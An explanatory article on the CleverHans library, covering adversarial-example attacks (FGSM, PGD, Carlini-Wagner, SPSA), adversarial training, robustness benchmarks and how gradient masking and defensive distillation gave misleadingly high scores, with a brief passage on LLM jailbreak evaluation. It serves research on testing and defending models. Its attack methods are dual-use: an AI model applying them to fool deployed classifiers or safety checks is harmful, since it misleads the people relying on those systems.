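# CleverHans: the adversarial-examples library started by Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow

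## What CleverHans was built to do

CleverHans is an open-source Python library that generates adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered or designed to make a machine-learning model err. Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, started it in September 2016. Researchers used it to measure how well a model, usually an image classifier, withstands adversarial examples, and to train models that withstand them better. Its founders wanted scores from different papers to be comparable.

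### The panda and the perturbation budget

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the photograph, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled correctly, and moved each pixel value up or down by a tiny amount. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled the second one a gibbon, with high confidence. The change was .007 on the network's numerical scale, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The pattern of changes looks like static, but the researchers computed it from the network's gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the network's error. Random static of the same strength does far less harm because its effects on the error mostly cancel out, while the computed changes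 all increase it.

Definitions differ on whether the change to the input has to be small. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a lecture, Goodfellow (2018) claimed credit for coining the term and argued for a broader definition, under which any input counts if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. He included a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The attack also doesn't have to succeed. If only successful attempts counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition.

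Before measuring anything, a tester has to decide what the attacker wants, knows and can do, a set of assumptions that security researchers call a threat model. Some attackers want any mistake at all, while others need a particular one. For example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a secure building has to be mistaken for a person who is allowed in. In a white-box setting the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its internal parameters, while in a black-box setting the attacker may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can still succeed, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. The attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, find images that fool the substitute, and then try them on the target.

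For images, researchers usually express the limit on an attacker as a single number, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon). It is the largest change the attack may make, measured in a stated norm, which is a rule for turning many pixel changes into one distance. Under the max norm, the most common choice, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε.

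Goodfellow's reason for the budget was to let testers reuse each picture's original label, not to keep the change invisible. To mark a model right or wrong on an altered picture, the tester needs to know the correct label, and paying people to look at every picture is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to turn a panda into anything else, the original label still applies. On this reasoning, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used an ε of .25. The change was visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

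The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the limit. Goodfellow compared distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because so many look like 7s. In Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the closest pair from different classes was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. A 4 with random noise added, still obviously a 4, was 4.8 from the clean version. A Euclidean limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn the 4 in the closest pair into the 9. The max norm put the two cases in a sensible order, with the noise at .3 and the closest pair of different digits at .76.

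Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, for a given threat model and budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a small linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6 percent of ordinary test images wrong. Under attack with an ε of .25, it got 99 percent wrong, so its robust accuracy was 1 percent.

### Robust model or weak attack?

A low score like that one is hard to argue with, since the tester can hold up the images that fooled the model. High scores are the awkward ones. What a user would like to know is whether *any* input within the budget fools the model. An attack is a search for such an input, and when the search comes back empty there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound:

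true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under the attack used

If one laboratory reports 70 percent accuracy under attack and another reports 40 percent, using an attack of the same name and the same perturbation budget, the first may have the better model, or its attack code may have a bug. A bug that weakens the attack makes the result look better, so nobody has much incentive to look for it.

Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) argued in *cleverhans v0.1*, a short technical report dated 3 October 2016, that benchmarks are not comparable unless everyone builds the adversarial examples with the same code. (Patrick McDaniel was Papernot's colleague at Penn State.) Their remedy was a reference implementation, a shared version of the attack that others could run on their own models. Researchers would use the library to report accuracy under attack, and developers would use it to make their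 models more robust.

The first version had only one attack and one defense. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the method behind the panda example, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The defense was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The code worked alongside TensorFlow, a Google library for building neural networks, and anyone could use it for free under the permissive MIT license. It came with no test data, so users still had to prepare their own and describe what they had done. Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*, an index entry for the project, gives the code repository's creation date as 15 September, less than three weeks before the report came out.

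The report's formula for FGSM multiplies ε by the gradient but leaves out the sign function that gives the method its name. A reader who coded the attack from that formula would have built a different attack, usually a much weaker one, because gradient values tend to be far smaller than one and the pixels would hardly move. The measured robust accuracy would then have been misleadingly high, so the omission seems to support the report's own argument by accident.

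Still, Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel promised too much. They wrote that researchers who used the library could "be assured that a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". Shared code rules out mistakes in reimplementing an attack, but a correctly coded attack can still be too weak to find a model's failures, and FGSM uses about as little time and computation as any attack. Goodfellow acknowledged in 2018 that early adversarial training with a fast attack had produced models that resisted that attack but failed against others that used more computation. By then the promise for the library had also narrowed to robustness against "the best known attacks".

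### The horse

CleverHans got its name, by way of music research, from a horse named Hans who lived in Germany around the turn of the 20th century. When people asked Hans to add, divide or factor numbers, he tapped out the answer with a hoof. Bob Sturm, then a lecturer in digital media at Queen Mary University of London, writes in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* that questioners tended to bow slightly while they asked and to straighten up when Hans reached the right number. Hans had learned to tap while they bowed. He could not answer correctly when he was blindfolded or when nobody present knew the answer.

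Sturm thought that much music software was in the same position. In *On horses in MIR* (music information retrieval), Sturm (2014) defined a "horse" as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat but works by using irrelevant characteristics. One such system sorted recordings into seven rhythms with 88 percent accuracy. Each rhythm in that dataset had a typical tempo, and the system had learned only tempo. When Sturm slightly changed the speed of the test recordings, accuracy dropped to chance.

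The cleverhans maintainers took the library's name from a talk by Sturm and its accompanying paper. They compared the horse to models that do very well on test data resembling their training data but don't grasp the task and do badly on other inputs. Adversarial examples expose this weakness, as a blindfold exposed the horse's. Sturm also noted that such a model may be good enough for its intended use, a point the library's documentation leaves out. A couple of years later, the whole field had to face the question of when the weakness matters in practice.

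In December 2016 Papernot and Goodfellow also started a CleverHans blog. In its first post, *Breaking things is easy*, they pointed out that most work in machine learning had so far assumed there was no opponent. Until recently this hadn't mattered much, because models failed so often on ordinary inputs that few people were interested in another way to make them fail. Now the models worked on ordinary inputs but were easy to break on purpose. Papernot and Goodfellow knew of many attacks and very few defenses, and hoped to have more effective defenses by December 2017.

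### Was this AI safety?

Goodfellow and Papernot also saw the work as a way to make progress on AI safety. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, posted on 24 February 2017, they and four co-authors presented adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem. They wrote that people who think about AI safety usually have in mind systems much more intelligent than humans, and ask how to make those systems behave as their designers intended. Nobody could test that in 2017, but simple models were already behaving in ways their designers did not intend, so researchers could start at once on a problem hard enough to deserve serious effort.

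The post gave other examples besides the panda. Researchers had printed an altered picture of a washer on plain paper and photographed it with a smartphone, and a classifier labeled the photo a safe. Others had made a game-playing program move its Pong paddle down when it should have moved up. An attacker might put stickers or paint on a stop sign so that a self-driving car would treat it as a yield sign. The co-authors ended the post by referring readers to CleverHans.

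The panda example is enough evidence that models can fail in ways nobody planned, and no later work has changed that. But adversarial examples were a good safety problem to work on only if real attackers behave like the ones in the benchmark or the solutions carry over to problems outside it.

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the scenarios that papers on defenses had offered as motivation and asked why an attacker in any of them would make only tiny changes. A driver who wants to beat a traffic camera can coat the license plate with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, or smear the plate with fake mud. Papernot and colleagues had suggested that a criminal might alter a check imperceptibly so that a machine reads a larger sum. But a bank teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch,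 and the bank will reverse the payment sooner, so ordinary forgery would work better. The group found no real-world case in which the attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original.

They also described an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed images until the model gets one wrong. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable to this, and many published defenses make models more vulnerable because they raise the error on ordinary images. People had been doing something like it for fun by showing granola bars, a traffic cone and a dachshund in costume to Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog.

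Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best MNIST defense of the day, which its designers had trained to resist max-norm changes of up to .3. Nobody had broken it within that limit. When the attacker could change the background pixels freely but had to leave the digit as it was, robust accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, required no knowledge of the model, and took a median of six tries.

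Goodfellow co-wrote this paper but partly disagreed with it in the text. His co-authors held that a model with more errors overall should count as less secure. Goodfellow replied that for security it matters more whether an attacker can find an error and repeat it. The points that FGSM reaches have zero volume in the space of possible images, yet an attacker can reach them in one step. In a footnote, Goodfellow also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that might later have security uses.

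Goodfellow conceded still more in the 2018 lecture. He called the norm-ball game, in which the attacker must stay within a fixed distance of a clean image, "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning". He considered it clear, difficult and good for basic research, but irrelevant for most practical purposes. He had hoped that some simple idea would win the game and also work outside it. Instead, the best defenses came from optimizing the benchmark score directly, and they stopped working when the attacker switched to a different norm. The blog's hope for December 2017 had also gone largely unfulfilled. Gilmer and colleagues counted more than 18 defenses that had passed their designers' tests but that other researchers had later shown to be ineffective.

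Their criticism weakens OpenAI's post less than the measurement that CleverHans had made convenient. The post's safety argument rested on a broad definition of adversarial examples that set no limit on the size of the change, so it included visible stickers on a stop sign. The library's first attack, and most papers of the time, tested only changes of limited size.

### From images to language models

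Later research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, was a harder test of the hope that solutions would carry over. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the toy problem of small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had contributed code to CleverHans.

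Robust accuracy has no clean counterpart for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. An attacker can use any text, so there is no budget. There is also no agreed right answer. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge whether the output is harmful, and attackers can fool that model too. Gradients tell an image attacker exactly which way to change each pixel, but they help far less with text because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as .007. According to Rando and colleagues, the strongest attacks often came from human experts instead of algorithms.

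They considered the objection that the problems look harder only because the field has turned to realistic attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. They accepted that demonstrating attacks on vaguely defined problems can be worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, however, they recommended returning to small, formal problems modeled on the bounded image perturbation, which at least let people compare results. They acknowledged that this problem was still unsolved, but argued that researchers who cannot make progress on it have little hope with less clearly defined ones.

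## Generating adversarial examples and training against them

Tests with CleverHans follow the same procedure for every attack. The user supplies a model, chooses an attack, and sets the norm, the perturbation budget and, for multi-step attacks, the size and number of steps. The attack returns altered inputs, and the user counts how many the model still classifies correctly.

The code for doing this changed a good deal between versions. The fullest account of the older design comes from Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which despite its date covers the library as it stood in 2018. Each attack was an object. The user wrapped the model in the library's own Model class, built an attack object around it and called the object's generate() method. For projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small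 gradient steps, the code looked roughly like this:

```
attack = MadryEtAl(model, sess=sess)
adv_x = attack.generate(x, eps=0.3, eps_iter=0.01, nb_iter=40,
                        clip_min=0., clip_max=1.)
```

MadryEtAl was the library's name for PGD, after Aleksander Madry, whose group introduced it. The second line produced no pictures yet. It only added the attack to TensorFlow's graph, a plan of the computation, and the user still had to run the graph on data. In version 4.0.0, which also supports other frameworks, an attack is a plain function that takes the model and returns the finished examples:

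```
adv_x = projected_gradient_descent(model, x, 0.3, 0.01, 40, np.inf,
                                   clip_min=0., clip_max=1.)
```

Here 0.3 is the budget, 0.01 is the step size, 40 is the number of steps, and np.inf selects the max norm. The clip values keep every pixel in the valid range. The library's *cifar10 tutorial* uses the same step settings and measures accuracy on the clean test images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples.

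The function is easier to call, but it can be misused in two ways. First, the model has to return logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Returning probabilities instead can weaken the attack. Second, neither call above supplies labels. According to CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation for a later release of the older design, the attack then treats the model's own prediction as the correct answer. This avoids "label leaking", in which a one-step attack computed from the true label leaves a pattern that reveals the label. But if the model already gets the clean image wrong, the attack pushes the prediction away from a wrong answer and may make it correct. A tester can pass the true labels, or count every image that the model gets wrong without any attack as a failure.

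The 2018 report describes eleven attacks, which differ in what they search for and vary greatly in how much computation they need. The compute figures below are examples based on the tutorial's PGD settings and the later documentation's defaults. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

| What the attack does | Attacks in v2.1.0 | Example of the work per image |
|---|---|---|
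| Takes one step within a budget | FGSM | 1 gradient |
| Takes many steps within a budget | Basic iterative method, PGD, momentum iterative method | PGD: 40 gradients |
| Looks for the smallest change that works | L-BFGS, Carlini-Wagner, elastic net, DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner: up to 5,000 gradients |
| Changes few input features | Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) | 1 gradient per class at every step |
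| Imitates another image inside the network | Feature adversaries | 10 gradients |
| Works without gradients | SPSA | 128 forward passes at every step |

### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, a measure of the model's error, θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the label. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇ₓ J for each input value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. The documentation of PyTorch, another neural-network framework, gives the method in this form. The 2018 CleverHans report still printed it without the sign function, as the first report had.

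A model with four inputs is enough to show the difference. Take a logistic model with weights (2, −3, 1, −2) and bias 1.3, which chooses the positive class when its logit is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) the logit is

1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.2

which corresponds to a 77 percent probability of the positive class, the correct one. The gradient of the loss is the weights multiplied by −0.23, the negative of the probability the model gives to the wrong class, or about (−0.46, 0.69, −0.23, 0.46). Its signs are (−, +, −, +). With ε at 0.2, FGSM moves the input to (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5). Each change lowers the logit by 0.2 times the size of its weight, and the sizes add up to 8, so the logit falls by 1.6 to −0.4. The model now chooses the wrong class. There are 16 ways to move each of the four values up or down by 0.2, and this is the only one that makes the logit negative.

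Without the sign function, the attack adds 0.2 times the gradient itself. The largest change is then 0.14 and the smallest 0.05, so the logit falls only to about 0.37 and the class doesn't flip. The two versions differ even more when the model is more confident. At a logit of 5, the gradient is less than 1 percent the size of the weights, while FGSM still moves every input by 0.2.

The CleverHans class is called FastGradientMethod, without "sign", because it also supports norms other than the max norm. For each norm, it finds the change that would most increase a linear model's loss. With a Euclidean budget of 0.2, the example's input moves 0.2 along the gradient, and the logit ends at 0.35. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the whole budget goes to the input feature with the largest weight, and the logit ends at 0.6. With the same budget of 0.2, only the max-norm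 attack flips the class.

### Many steps within a budget: PGD

For a linear model one max-norm step is already the best attack, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, and a single large step can overshoot or go in a direction that stops being useful. The basic iterative method therefore repeats FGSM with a small step size α and recomputes the gradient each time. PGD adds a random starting point. The CleverHans source code for PGD goes through these steps:

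1. Add random noise, no larger than the budget, to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and take an FGSM step of size α.
3. Where a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
4. Clip all pixels to the valid range, and return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π stands for the corrections in steps 3 and 4. The same class runs the basic iterative method when the user turns off the random start.

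Every step needs a fresh gradient, so forty steps take about forty times as much computation as FGSM, and each restart from a new random point adds the same amount again. One run on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, takes 400,000 gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked only a quarter of the test images to save computation, and reported accuracies about half a point higher than those in the public ranking.

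The step size and number of steps also limit how far the attack can move a pixel. Forty steps of 0.01 can move it by 0.4 in total. With ε at 0.3, a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range is 0.6 from the other edge, so the attack can't move it all the way across. Cutting the number of steps to save time without raising the step size weakens the attack further and raises the model's score.

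The momentum iterative method keeps a running total of past gradients, so that one misleading gradient doesn't turn the attack around. A version of it that attacked several models at once won both the targeted and the non-targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. (A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class.)

### The smallest change that works

A budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image. Carlini-Wagner, L-BFGS, elastic net and DeepFool look for the nearest input the model gets wrong, so they give a distance. In the four-input example, the nearest point on the boundary between the classes is at a Euclidean distance of 1.2/√18, or about 0.28. With such distances for a whole test set, a tester can work out the accuracy under attack for any Euclidean budget.

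L-BFGS was the first of these attacks, and takes its name from a general-purpose optimizer. It minimizes the squared distance to the original image on condition that the model gives a chosen wrong label. That condition is awkward for an optimizer, because a label either changes or doesn't. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner replaced it with a penalty that shrinks smoothly as the model gets closer to a mistake:

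minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here δ is the change to the image. In the non-targeted version, f is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, or zero once another class has a higher logit. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing a misclassification relative to keeping the change small. If c is too low, the attack leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too high, the attack causes a misclassification but changes the image more than necessary.

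The attack therefore runs the optimization several times. It starts with a small c, raises it after a failure, lowers it after a success, and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds. It writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. The confidence setting makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin.

The attack's documented defaults are five values of c with up to 1,000 optimization steps for each, though a run may stop early if it makes no progress. For 10,000 images, that could require computing 50 million gradients, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. Papernot and colleagues called the attack powerful but often much slower than others, and suggested fixing c to save time.

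Elastic net is a variation on Carlini-Wagner that also penalizes the L1 norm. Pixels that would change by less than a set threshold keep their original values, so the attack changes fewer pixels but changes them more. Papernot and colleagues cited experiments in which it fooled adversarially trained models. DeepFool takes less computation but can't target a particular wrong class. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest class boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. The four-input example is linear, so DeepFool would reach the boundary in one step.

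### Few pixels, hidden layers and no gradients

JSMA limits how many pixels change rather than how much each one changes. It computes how each pixel affects every class's score, then looks for pixels that raise the target class's score while lowering the combined score of the other classes. The library's code changes the best pair of pixels and repeats the process until the model predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit. A 784-pixel MNIST digit has more than 300,000 possible pairs, and larger images have far more.

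To make a feature adversary, the attacker picks two images and a layer of the network, then alters the first image, within a max-norm limit, until it produces activations in that layer similar to those of the second. The altered image can then resemble the second in the network's internal representation as well as in its label.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is for attacking models whose gradients are missing or useless, for example because a defense relies on gradient masking. It makes small random changes to the image, measures how the loss changes, and estimates a gradient from the differences. With the documented default of 128 altered images per step, 100 steps take 12,800 forward passes for one original image.

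Later releases added attacks that moved further from the original design. One needs only the model's final labels. Another uses no norm and instead tries shifting the image and rotating it by up to 30 degrees, which is closer to the kind of attacker Gilmer and colleagues had in mind.

### Adversarial training

For all these attacks, version 2.1.0 had one defense. The report's section on defenses promises "the following defenses" and lists only adversarial training. The user handed the training function an attack's output along with the ordinary data, and the function minimized the average of two losses:

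½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x′, y)

where x′ is the adversarial version of x, with the same label. Because x′ came from the graph, the attack ran again on every batch against the model as it then was. A fixed set of adversarial examples would soon be out of date, since the model changes as it learns.

The tutorials for the plain-function design drop the clean half. In both the CIFAR-10 tutorial and the *mnist tutorial*, a 40-step PGD example replaces each clean image. Training then approximates a contest:

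minimize over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ within the budget

PGD performs the inner maximization, and ordinary training then minimizes the loss on the resulting examples. Each update needs about 41 gradients instead of one, so the obvious way to reduce computation is to train with FGSM.

Training with FGSM can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 models trained with FGSM and tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At a max-norm budget of 2/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel, accuracy under attack was 74.72 percent. At 12/255 it fell to zero, although accuracy on clean images was still 80.23 percent. This collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, is an extreme form of the weakness that Goodfellow acknowledged in 2018, and a tester who used only FGSM could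 miss it completely.

One-step training has since become more reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Only multi-step training did better in the comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

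### How robust are the best models now?

Researchers usually measure robustness on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, tests entries with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score when a stronger attack finds more mistakes. Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking misses later work. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported a higher score than that of the top-ranked model.

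| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of RobustBench, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Most of these gains still come from adversarial training, but with far more data and computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The 2024 model used another 300 million synthetic ones, and Wu and colleagues used 50 million. To measure the effect of synthetic images, they also trained a smaller model on different mixtures of real and synthetic data. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85 percent with real images alone and 73.77 percent with nine synthetic images for every real one.

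These scores are upper bounds too. A 2024 model called MeanSparse scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, higher than anything in the table, but its score fell to 73.10 percent when researchers used an attack adapted to its design.

Accuracy under attack is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top RobustBench entry keeps 42.66 percent accuracy at the same budget. On ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues list a leading model at 62.3 percent in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), but for a budget half as large.

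Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images, which is a big drawback for anyone who doesn't expect an attacker. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with normally trained models of the same or similar architecture and found that the robust ones were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

More computation may not close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), the paper behind the top RobustBench entry, fits curves to the results of many training runs and predicts that current techniques would level off near 90 percent on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation. The prediction is extrapolated from results well below 90 percent, and a new technique could change that limit.

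Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust models classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but the models in a pair always gave opposite answers, so their average had to be 50 percent. A better test used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. These agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

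## Reporting a robustness score and checking it

A robust accuracy of 70 percent means little unless the reader knows how the tester measured it. In the library's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the maintainers ask anyone who publishes a score to use a numbered release and to name the release, the attack and all settings that affect it. They recommend the latest release, unless a researcher is comparing a result with an older paper and needs the release that paper used. The library's first report also asked users to describe how they prepared their data.

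The README's example of how to word a result reports an accuracy of 71.3 percent on a test set altered by FastGradientMethod with a max-norm ε of 0.3. The 97.9 percent in the library's technical report is also part of a wording example, and neither figure is a finding about any model.

The example sentence leaves out the dataset, the accuracy on clean images and the pixel scale. The scale matters because an ε of 0.3 lets the attacker change a pixel by 30 percent of its range if values run from 0 to 1, but by only 15 percent if they run from −1 to 1.

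Even the name of an attack can be ambiguous. In the GitHub issue *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, one user suspected that CleverHans's PGD lacked a step, because the code from Madry's group rescales the gradient before each move. Another answered that PGD in the strict sense has no such rescaling, so CleverHans was right to omit it. Both seem to have missed that CleverHans does rescale the gradient. Its PGD code makes each move by calling the FGSM code with the step size as the budget, and under the Euclidean norm that code always moves the image by exactly that distance. If people who have read the code can be unsure what it does, someone who sees only "PGD" in a paper has little chance of knowing, though a version number would at least show which code to check.

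### Which versions can be compared?

Most software projects raise the first part of a version number when a change may break users' programs, and the last part when they fix a bug. The CleverHans developers also raised the first part when a bug fix changed benchmark results. They did this as early as v1.0.0. According to CleverHans' *Releases* page, that version fixed one bug that had weakened both the attacks and the training of models, and another that could make accuracy look higher than it was. After the fixes, a user's program might have run as before but produced different scores.

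Papernot announced version 3.0 in November 2018 on the *cleverhans dev* mailing list on Google Groups. Many of its attacks were stronger, and the developers warned users not to compare results from 2.x with results from 3.x. If an old model kept 60 percent accuracy under attacks from v2.1.0 and a new one keeps 55 percent under attacks from v3.0.0, the new model may still be more robust. The only way to find out is to test both with the same release.

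Six days after v3.0.0, the developers released v3.0.1, which fixed PGD's eps argument, the setting for the perturbation budget. They didn't explain in the release notes what the bug did. If it only stopped the program with an error, 3.0.1 was the right version number, but if PGD had been using the wrong budget, the fix changed scores and the release should have been 4.0.0 under their own rule. The same release corrected the point at which SPSA stops early, which could also have affected scores. Tests that produced PGD or SPSA scores with v3.0.0 are therefore worth rerunning.

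### Gradient masking

Using the same release makes two scores comparable, but both can still be far too high. The founders overlooked this in 2016 when they promised that high accuracy "corresponds to a robust model". A year later, in the post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot made the stronger claim that high accuracy against a CleverHans attack "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". Earlier in the same post, they had acknowledged that a test can't rule out failures it hasn't found. Ruling them out takes a proof that covers every allowed input, and the tools for such proofs were immature. Researchers had demonstrated the first such tool only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units.

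Gradient masking is one way for a correctly coded attack to give a misleading score. The defense hides the gradients that the attack needs, but the adversarial examples remain. OpenAI's 2017 post on adversarial examples explains this with a thought experiment:

1. A model rates a picture as 99.9 percent airplane and 0.1 percent cat. A tiny change to a pixel changes these numbers slightly, so the gradient shows the attacker how to make "cat" more likely.
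2. The defender makes the model return only the word "airplane". A tiny change now has no effect on the output. The gradient is zero, and an attack that follows gradients gets nowhere.
3. Every picture that the model used to classify as a cat is still a cat to the model. Measured robust accuracy has gone up, but true robust accuracy is the same as before.
4. The attacker trains a substitute model, as in other black-box attacks. The substitute has usable gradients, and adversarial examples made with them often fool the defended model too.

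Goodfellow, Papernot and their co-authors considered only two defenses significant at the time, adversarial training and defensive distillation. They acknowledged that both accidentally masked gradients. Adversarial examples made on another model often fooled a defended model even when a direct attack on it failed.

Other defenses had the same problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They distinguished three types of hidden gradient and developed attack techniques for each.

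### Defensive distillation

Papernot had a defense of this kind before CleverHans existed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a change to the way a network learns probabilities. A classifier normally turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, here with an added setting T, the temperature:

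pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. In defensive distillation, the designer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities. An image of a digit might be labeled 80 percent 7 and 20 percent 1. The designer then trains a second network on these labels at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 before using the network.

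Early results for defensive distillation looked excellent. On MNIST, it cut the success rate of JSMA, an attack that changes few pixels, from 97 percent to 0.45 percent. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that FGSM with an ε of 0.3 fooled an ordinary network on 88.03 percent of test images but a distilled one on less than 1.5 percent. The first release of CleverHans, two months later, included only one attack, FGSM. A user who followed all the reporting rules could have published a robust accuracy of about 98 percent for this defense.

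That same July, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why attacks on defensive distillation had failed. During training, the network's logits grow about 100 times larger to compensate for being divided by T. When T is set back to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer scaled down. In their distilled network, the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

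Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 5 higher in an ordinary network. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.7 percent, and the gradient is still usable. In the distilled network the lead would be 500 and the probability about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the usual loss is then also zero, so it gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to move the image. Papernot and McDaniel's group had reported in 2015 that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and they thought this was why it worked. The smaller gradients did explain why the attacks failed, but the network was no more robust.

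Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T again before computing the gradient. This can't change which logit is largest, so they were still attacking the same classifier. With this and two smaller changes to JSMA, they made the network give their chosen wrong label to 96.4 percent of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Weeks later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three new attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation. The failure of distillation, Papernot's own defense, had therefore already shown how misleading a high robustness score could be when the first CleverHans report promised that high scores would be reliable.

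JSMA limits how many pixels change, so its results can't be compared directly with scores for a max-norm budget. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) provide a better comparison in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They trained a distilled network, attacked 100 MNIST images with 50 steps of PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 95 percent. When they made the attack use the logits instead of the softmax output, accuracy fell to 1 percent.

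The paper gives the budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. With 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain gray, so a very low score would be unsurprising. But Pintor and colleagues also ran two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD left accuracy at 99 percent with a loss based on the softmax and cut it to zero with a loss based only on the logits, so the difference in the loss is enough to explain the misleading score.

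CleverHans users can run into the same problem even if their model returns logits, as the library requires, because PGD's default loss applies the softmax to those logits. In the 3.x code, users can replace that loss with the loss_fn setting.

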